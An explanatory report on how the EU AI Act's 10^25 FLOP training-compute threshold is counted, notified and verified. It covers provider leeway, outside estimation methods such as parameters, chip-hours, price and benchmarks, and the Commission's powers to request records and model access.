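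Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter little, because compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. That is true of a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold on any reasonable estimate. But the leeway benefits providers whose models are just above the threshold. They can choose the formula, the utilisation figure and the boundary between a failed experiment and a rejected sample. Each choice may be defensible, but a provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties can choose whatever lowers the total each time. A more cautious competitor with an identical model would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and take on those duties.

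"Best judgement" also makes such a provider harder to challenge. If the standard is what the provider honestly believed, the Commission may have to show both that the estimate was wrong and that the provider had no good reason to believe it. The leeway also has a fairer use, because it lets a company with little experience of compute accounting make an honest estimate without fearing that a small error will count against it.

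The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If it assumed 32 percent utilisation when its logs recorded 35 percent, the AI Office could ask why. A wide margin is harder to justify after training, when the company has measurements instead of forecasts, but the guidelines do not narrow the margin then.

The Commission could reduce the leeway by adopting delegated acts, which would be binding, unlike the guidelines. Article 53(5), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, allows it to set out in such acts how providers measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable.

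### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The notification must include the information needed to demonstrate this (European Commission, *Article 52*).

The duty can arise before training begins. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate the model's cumulative compute before starting the pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period starts. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute.

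Suppose the company in the example settles its plan on 1 March, including the synthetic data, and intends to start pre-training on 20 March. It estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. If the plan instead contains no synthetic data and the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the company does not have to notify anyone yet. Suppose it then decides on 10 April to generate the 10 trillion tokens and replace some of the remaining training text with the best of them. It now knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 24 April.

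If a company's plans are still changing, it is less clear when the company "knows" that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues traced how certainty about training compute grows during development, from infrastructure planning three to twelve months before training to the final figure at the end. They favoured treating the company as knowing once it commits its chips and fixes the configuration, usually a few days to two weeks before pre-training. If a company does this three days before pre-training and takes the full two weeks allowed for notification, the Commission may not hear of the model until 11 days into training.

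They also noted that some companies may move towards training a model continuously rather than in separate runs. Compute would then build up gradually, and the company would never commit to it all at once. They suggested the duty should arise when such a company commits to a training programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

Under the guidelines, the notification should give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. Rounding can hide which side of the threshold a model is on. A provider whose model used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, would report 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly at it.

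Erben and colleagues recommended more detailed notifications that include the number and type of chips for each training phase, the expected utilisation, and minimum and maximum training times, so that the regulator could check the calculation. They also proposed follow-up reports when training ends and when the model is final. The Commission's notification instructions include no such reports for models above the threshold, so its figure may remain a forecast unless it asks for an update.

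The provider notifies the Commission, not the public. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but it must also protect trade secrets. The public may therefore learn that a model is on the list without learning its training compute.

### The figure on file

Providers must record training compute even for models well below the threshold, because it is part of the technical documentation that Article 53(1)(a) requires them to give the AI Office on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the documentation's minimum contents, including the computational resources used for training ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

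A company that does not publish its chatbot's training compute should still have the figure in its files. The exceptions are older models with the August 2027 deadline and some open-source models.

The same documentation should contain most of what the Office needs to check the figure. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the model's architecture and number of parameters among the required contents. Annex XI also requires the number of data points used in training. With these, the Office could often apply the 6 · P · D formula and compare the result with the provider's figure. Energy use could provide a separate check, but a provider that does not know its energy use may derive it from the compute. The two figures will then agree even if the compute figure is wrong.

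However, the detail required depends on the model's size and risk profile, and a provider that considers its model ordinary may have recorded only the narrower count. For the model in the example, that count would be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the 2.0 × 10^24 used to generate synthetic data. The Office would need to ask for the cumulative total and a list of what the provider left out.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, includes a standard form for this documentation. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the form covers the information that providers need for Article 53(1)(a) and (b), so it includes compute. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Providers give those companies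 their items without being asked. They share the items for the authorities only when the AI Office requests them, and the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request.

Providers that sign the Code also commit to updating the form when the model changes. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* adds that they must keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model reached the market. If updates increase a model's training compute, those versions could show roughly when it passed the threshold, and so when the systemic-risk duties began.

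Anyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) mentions trade secrets and requires recipients to protect the information against cyberattack. A provider can therefore refuse to publish its compute for commercial reasons, but those reasons do not justify withholding it from the AI Office.

### Open-source models below the threshold

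The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) covers this documentation if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. The Code's documentation measures do not apply to these models either.

The open-source exemption applies only if the model is not in the systemic-risk class, which usually depends on its compute. But the exemption also removes the duty to keep the document in which the AI Office would look for the compute figure. If a provider says that its open-source model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, there may be no official record to check that figure against.

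The European Commission justifies the exemption by the openness of these models, which helps outsiders estimate training compute. But publishing the weights does not reveal how much private synthetic data the company generated and discarded. If the company in the example released its model under an open licence, anyone who knew the size of the training set could calculate the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP used for training, but not the additional 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP that takes the model over the threshold.

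The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open source". A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires companies to obtain a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if its provider charges for access to it. Many chatbots run on models whose weights can be downloaded but whose licences contain such restrictions, and the providers of those models must keep the full documentation.

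An exempt provider still has to notify the Commission if its model passes 10^25 FLOP, so it needs to estimate the compute whenever the model might come close. Under the guidelines, any provider that makes an estimate should also document its assumptions, but the guidelines are not binding. The Commission can still request information from the provider, which may have to reconstruct the figure from old chip logs and invoices if it kept no records.

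## Estimating training compute from outside the company

Researchers and journalists usually have to estimate the training compute of a chatbot's model to judge whether it passed 10^25 FLOP, and so does the AI Office until the provider answers its questions. Outsiders can use the same two formulas as providers, with guesses in place of the company's records. They can also work backwards from information the company cannot easily hide, such as its prices or the model's test scores.

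The research nonprofit Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models and explains how it estimates their compute. It classes 1,102 of them as notable, for example because they set a new state of the art. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that about half of these notable models had no compute figure, and that many of the gaps were among the newest leading models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, which scores large developers on what they disclose, found that training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The models most likely to exceed the threshold are therefore often the ones with the least public information.

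### Parameters and training tokens

If a company discloses a model's active parameters and training tokens, an outsider only has to multiply them together and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test case because its developer published the inputs to both formulas. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

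6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the threshold. Someone who used the total number of parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, including 2.664 million for pre-training. The H800 has the same peak performance on 16-bit numbers as the H100. At full utilisation, the pre-training hours would have produced 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is 3.3 × 10^24, so the chips ran at about 35 percent of their peak. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. An outsider who knew only the GPU hours would therefore have estimated between 2.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the true figure.

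But DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. An outsider who knew this and applied the usual 30 to 50 percent to the higher peak would have estimated between 5.7 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate would have been worse than one made without knowing about the 8-bit training, and up to almost three times too high, because the chips achieved only about 17 percent of their 8-bit peak. All of these estimates still put DeepSeek-V3 below the threshold. For a model with three times the compute, the choice of peak could have determined whether the estimate crossed it.

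Developers of closed models seldom publish the parameter count or the number of training tokens. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. With open-weight models, anyone can read the parameter count from the files but may have to guess the number of tokens. They can assume a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio varies widely. It was about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B and 400 for DeepSeek-V3, counting active parameters. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, those two ratios give 2.3 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the parameter count alone may not show whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

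Sometimes a company discloses its training compute only relative to another model's. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just below the threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless recorded 1.0 × 10^25, the figure the developer had reported for the earlier Inflection-2. It assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute because it outperformed the earlier model. The assumption is reasonable, but it changes which side of the threshold the model falls on.

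### Chips and time

Epoch AI illustrates the hardware formula with OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed the training time, about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, but not the number format or the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Guessing the utilisation introduces only a modest error, since the typical range spans less than a factor of two. That range rests on little public evidence, however. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The number format can matter more than utilisation. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported training for one week on one V100 but didn't give the number format, which Epoch AI thinks could change the result by a factor of four.

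Companies disclose the size of a cluster more readily than the length of a training run. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. That is enough to determine whether the model passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even without the duration. The chips belong to a newer and faster generation than the H100, but even at H100 speed and 30 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per second. They would pass the threshold in under four days, and a run of that size very likely lasted longer.

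For a smaller cluster, the classification can depend on how long training ran. The 8,000 H100s in the previous section's example, running at 35 percent utilisation, need about 42 days to reach the threshold. An outsider who knew everything except whether training lasted 40 days or 45 could not classify the model.

### Cost and power

If a company discloses what training cost, an outsider can divide that figure by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours, then apply the hardware formula. According to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). From comments like these, Epoch AI estimated that training took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

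The bottom of that range is barely above the threshold, and it is easy to get a lower figure. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when estimating its own training costs, $20 million buys 10 million hours. On H100s at 30 percent utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At $3 per hour, the total falls to 7.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

It is also often unclear what a cost figure includes. A company might give the cost of the final training run alone, or add failed runs, experiments and salaries. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* uses "training compute" to mean only the final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so an estimate based on total development budgets could wrongly rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 in training compute. The EU's count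 matches neither figure exactly, since it excludes most failed experiments but includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

An outsider can also estimate the number of chips from a data centre's power draw. Epoch AI calculates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.08 (the 2025 value) for cooling and other losses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts of the site's power draw. An outsider who learned that a data centre drew 11 megawatts could infer that it held about 8,000 H100s.

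That answer is right for the example only if the company used the whole site for this model and the outsider knows the type of chip. A data centre may run several training jobs at once, or spend much of its capacity answering users' questions. Companies often announce planned capacity, which is even weaker evidence of what they used. Power data is therefore better evidence that a company could have passed the threshold than that a particular model did.

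### Price and speed of responses

Anyone can measure how fast a chatbot responds and look up what the developer charges for its model. Speed and price both depend partly on the number of active parameters, because a model with more of them does more computation and reads more from memory for each token.

To write a token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight can read 26.8. If a service writes 130 tokens per second for one user on eight such chips, it can read at most about 206 gigabytes per token. That allows roughly 200 billion active parameters if each takes one byte. But if the company uses sixteen chips and stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit rises to about 800 billion. Some services also use a small model to draft tokens that the main model checks in batches, which raises the speed further. Slow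 output is also weak evidence of a large model, because the company may be sharing the chips among many users to save money.

Price has a similar weakness. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters, running on H100s at $2 per hour and 30 percent utilisation, therefore costs about $0.37 per million tokens to run. If the developer charges $3, the model could have 100 billion active parameters and a gross margin of almost 90 percent, or 800 billion and almost no margin. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing the company's costs.

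The same prices can fit different estimates of a model's size and training compute, depending on these assumptions. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, had used prices to help estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in its initial training. In December 2026 Anthropic indicated that many of its models had used less compute than outsiders thought. Nesov then lowered his estimates to perhaps 450 billion active parameters and half as much hardware. To fit the same prices, he assumed lower utilisation when the model answers users. He also assumed half as many training tokens per parameter.

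Even a perfect estimate of model size would not reveal the number of training tokens. Price and speed can help rule out extreme sizes, but they are poor evidence of whether a model's training compute is above the threshold.

### Benchmark scores

When a company discloses almost nothing about how it trained a model, outsiders have to estimate the training compute from the model's performance. Models trained with more compute get higher benchmark scores on average, so the estimate is the amount of compute that would normally produce the observed scores.

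Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using other models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Its final estimate is the median across the benchmarks. Because developers get better performance from the same compute over time, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

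To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of this size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
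| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The method put Qwen2.5 72B well above 10^25 FLOP, although the model's training compute was below that. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the method also overestimated the compute of a Llama 3 model, at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24.

The method tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model scores better for the same compute, and estimates from the old curves are too high. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models Epoch had estimated this way. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their extra computation while answering.

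Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, and anyone using curves based on older models would mistake them for the result of a larger pretraining run.

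High scores may be evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, but they cannot show that its provider failed to report a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The example model as an outsider sees it

The model in the previous section had 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including 2.0 × 10^24 for private synthetic data. Suppose that the company publishes none of this. From the model's speed and price, an outsider guesses that it has 60 to 200 billion active parameters, and from comparable models that it trained on 10 to 30 trillion tokens. The lowest and highest combinations are

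6 × (6 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The top of the range is ten times the bottom, and the threshold lies between them. The table shows how the range would change if the outsider learned one more fact. The hardware and cost estimates assume H100s, 16-bit numbers and 30 to 50 percent utilisation. The cost estimate also assumes a price between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour.

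| What the outsider learns | Estimate (FLOP) | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Benchmark scores typical of 1.1 × 10^25, with the average error | 5.0 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| Training cost: $17 million | 6.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| Training tokens: 15 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| Active parameters: 100 billion | 6.0 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 |
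| Chip-hours: 8.64 million | 9.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 |

The number of chip-hours narrows the range most, because it already combines the effects of model size and training data. Knowing it would make a figure above the threshold more likely than not, but the outsider would still need the utilisation to settle the classification. The model exceeds the threshold if utilisation was above about 32.5 percent, and the company's logs record 35 percent.

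If an outsider knew both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, they could calculate a single compute figure, but it would wrongly fall below the threshold because it would leave out the compute used to generate the private synthetic data. Chip-hours include that compute, provided that the company's figure covers data generation as well as training. For a model this close to the threshold, what a disclosed figure covers therefore matters as much as how precise it is.

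Combining methods adds less confidence than it would if they were independent, because several estimates can agree by sharing a mistake. The estimates from cost and chip-hours both depend on the same assumption about utilisation, and outsiders often choose their guesses about model size and training tokens to match other models with similar scores.

### Epoch AI's estimates and its count

Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three confidence levels, each with a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate is confident if the developer reports the inputs, or if only the utilisation is missing. It is usually speculative if the researchers had to assume plausible values for both hardware and training time. Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because the information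 on the model's training came second-hand.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic released in May 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and labels the figure speculative. Epoch reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4, as the larger model, had almost certainly taken more than 3.5 Sonnet. It concluded that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

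That whole range is above the threshold, but the "speculative" label allows for much more error. If the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 were too high by a factor of 31, the true figure would be 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The narrower range reflects what the researchers thought likely for this model, while the label is a general warning about estimates made with so little information. Together, they make it very probable that Opus 4's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP but do not prove it.

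Epoch AI's published count, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch names another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It does not count later versions built on the same model separately, which is close to the Commission's approach. To find candidates, it reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware, models with high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on the repository Hugging Face.

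The count of 33 is approximate. Epoch AI took the compute figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one of these models, Inflection-2. Eight have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Six of the others have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so close to the threshold that correcting a small error could remove them from the list. Some of the 22 uncertain models may also belong on it.

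The number has probably grown a good deal since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated from earlier releases and forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Our World in Data reported that Epoch AI's highest estimate in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures is a count of systemic-risk models in the legal sense. Epoch AI's estimates include the compute used to train the models that developers built on, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the EU adds it to the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, but that developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data and train models to reason. An estimate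 that covers only pre-training may therefore now fall well short of the legal total.

### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

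The statement fits the errors described above. Developers had become more efficient, and people who estimated compute from capability or price mistook some of the improvement for extra compute. But Kaplan did not publish a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate how large the errors were or correct their methods. Although he did publish the company's pretraining loss over time, companies measure loss on different datasets, and nobody outside can convert it into FLOP without knowing how efficiently Anthropic trains.

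Kaplan's figure is also an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, while the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. His statement would fit both a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the EU threshold, and one trained with 9 × 10^24, which is below it. backslashN quotes a further remark that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10^26, but they could still be above 10^25. The statement covers only most of the year's models, so it leaves open which ones exceeded 10^26. Nesov reads it as compatible with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

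Anthropic may not count compute the way the EU does. According to backslashN, the company said on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which make up most of what the guidelines add to pre-training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Counting that compute would not change whether the presumption applies to a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could for one at 9 × 10^24.

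The statement does not directly contradict the estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but it is a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. The model would be below the threshold only if the estimate were more than 15 times too high. Nesov's correction to the Opus 4 series, which seemed large to people who follow these figures, was much smaller than that.

### How far above the threshold is enough

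An outside estimate is strong evidence when it is further from the threshold than the method is likely to be wrong. Epoch AI's confidence levels allow a rough calculation. If an estimate is reliable to within a factor of 3, it has to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the whole 90 percent interval is above the line:

| Confidence level | Interval entirely above 10^25 if the estimate is over | Interval entirely below 10^25 if the estimate is under |
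|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

GPT-6 Astra's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP passes the strictest of these tests, and the size of its cluster supports the same conclusion. A provider that claimed such a model was below 10^25 would have to explain why the estimate was almost 100 times too high. Claude Opus 4 would pass if its estimate were rated "likely", but it fails because the estimate is rated "speculative". DeepSeek-V3's estimate is just low enough to pass the corresponding test for being below the threshold.

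Estimates below the threshold deserve more caution than the table suggests, because outsiders usually leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data and may miss later training. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of compute that counts toward it, about twice the amount used in its main training. That is unlikely, but a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would need only another 2 × 10^24.

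An outside estimate between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even a good one, cannot settle whether a model is above the 10^25 threshold. For example, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 based on benchmark scores is a good reason to ask the provider for its figure, but it is very weak evidence that the provider broke the law by not reporting the model. Whether the Commission may base a decision on such an estimate is a separate legal question.

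### Checking a reported figure against the hardware

A provider's own figure may be wrong. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU relies on companies to report their own compute and has no independent technical means of verifying it. He reviews 20 ways hardware could help with monitoring, verification or enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use.

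The simplest and most practical option is to use the records that cloud companies already keep for billing. These show which chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates them as usable now. They would give a regulator the chip-hours, the most informative single fact in the example above. But each company's records cover only its own cloud, and many large developers train in their own data centres, where no outside supplier keeps such records.

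Software can also help distinguish training from other computing work by patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested how they perform when a company tries to disguise its training. Power use alone is a less reliable signal, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw power in much the same way.

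Chips that securely count their own operations would come closest to measuring the quantity the Act uses. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are for debugging, and software with low-level access to the chip can reach them. According to estimates Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become widespread. Even then, the regulator would still need the company's records, because a chip's count would not show whether the operations went into a discarded experiment or a rejected batch of synthetic data, which the EU's rules treat differently.

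## How the Commission can compel the missing figures

An outside estimate can give the European Commission a reason to ask a provider about a model's training compute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel an answer. The AI Act gives it several tools, from informal dialogue to fines, and the AI Office handles most of this work. The table lists the tools in the order they are usually used.

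| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can demand | Penalty for refusal or false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | At any time | Nothing, since cooperation is voluntary | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs information to assess compliance | The provider's documentation and any other necessary information | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model | Access to the model | Fine |
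| Requested measures (Article 93) | When a measure is necessary and appropriate | Compliance with neglected duties, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not applicable |

The Commission can skip the dialogue, and it can fine a provider for breaking the Act without first requesting a measure.

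### Asking for the figure

The AI Office can ask a provider how much compute it used. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, also allows a "structured dialogue" before a formal request. A provider with good records may be glad to settle the matter this way. But providers can also give a round number without explaining it, and the Office must then decide whether to make a formal request.

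A formal request can cover the documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first, so it could send a request based on a rough outside estimate of the model's compute, or with no estimate at all. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, but must give good reasons.

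The Commission sets the deadline for the reply and can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information*. These fines are separate from any fine for failing to notify the Commission of the model, so a provider that understates its compute in a reply can breach both the duty to answer accurately and the duty to notify.

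A provider asked to estimate its cumulative training compute can rely on the 30 percent margin in the guidelines and on its own "best judgement". The Commission can remove that leeway by asking for the logs instead, because the provider either hands over the complete logs or does not. The Office can then calculate the figure itself from the logs.

### The records that would settle a dispute

Suppose the company behind the example model tells the AI Office that training used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true total is 1.1 × 10^25. The Office asks for the company's GPU-hour logs, which record 8.64 million hours on H100s. The logs alone cannot disprove the company's figure, because those hours would produce 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP at a plausible utilisation of about 29 percent.

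But the logs also record an average utilisation of 35 percent. That gives about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to explain a gap of roughly 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap exists because the company left out the 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP it used to generate synthetic data, which is recorded in its synthetic data logs.

The Office can check the rest of the total against the run configurations, which are the settings engineers use to start a training run. A model that processed 4 million tokens per step for 3.75 million steps trained on 15 trillion tokens. The configurations also specify the number format, which the Office needs for the hardware formula.

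Article 91 covers some of these records more clearly than others:

| Record | What it shows | Does Article 91 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | The amount of training data | Plainly, because the technical documentation must include the number of data points |
| Run configurations | Tokens per step, number of steps, number format | Very probably, as additional information |
| GPU-hour and utilisation logs | The inputs to the hardware formula | Very probably, as additional information |
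| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours as another company recorded them | Very probably, for the provider's own copies |
| Synthetic data logs | How much data a model generated, including rejected samples | Arguable, though the Commission has the better case |
| Logs of failed experiments | Whether the provider left out the right runs | Arguable |

The dispute over most of these would be about the word "necessary". A provider could argue that it has already given the Commission a total and that the raw logs add nothing. That argument is weak when the total is in doubt, because the duty to notify depends on the compute the company actually used.

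A provider has a stronger argument for withholding logs of synthetic data generation. The duty to count that compute comes from the Act's preamble and the non-binding guidelines, so a provider that rejects this reading could call the logs irrelevant. The Commission could reply that it needs them to assess a disputed part of the total. Logs of failed experiments are even harder to demand, because most of that compute does not count. But without them the AI Office cannot check whether the company has labelled compute spent on rejected synthetic data, which does count, as a failed experiment.

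A more serious gap in Article 91 is that the Commission can address a request only to the provider of the model. It therefore cannot use the article to demand billing records from a cloud company that only rented out the chips, although those records would be the best independent check. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission question other companies that may know about a suspected infringement and inspect a company's premises. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no power to search offices.

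The Commission has the most trouble getting the figures when the provider did not train the model, like the Canadian company in the earlier example. It can send that company a request, but not the American developer that has the logs. A company also cannot hand over logs it has deleted. The Act requires it to keep technical documentation, but does not expressly require it to keep the raw logs behind the compute figure.

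The Office may learn of such records from someone inside the company. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer who knows that the reported total omits a large batch of synthetic data could tell the Office which logs to request.

### Access to the model

If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives a second ground for evaluation, which is to investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk. The first ground is safer if the model's classification is disputed. An evasive reply to a request for information therefore makes it easier for the Office to demand access.

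*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets the practical rules. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can request access through an API, as well as access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot obstruct the tests with a very slow connection, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

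This access is broad, but it is better suited to measuring a model's capabilities than its training compute. The weights show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, so the Office would have the same problem as an outsider estimating the compute of an open-weight model.

Source code could help more if it includes the training code and its settings, because the code that runs the finished chatbot would not reveal how long the training lasted. Access to the hosting infrastructure may not reveal this either, since a company may train a model in one data centre and serve it from another. The AI Office could argue that employee-level access includes the internal systems where engineers look up old training runs. The provider could answer that Article 92 gives access only to a model, and that the Commission has to request training records under Article 91.

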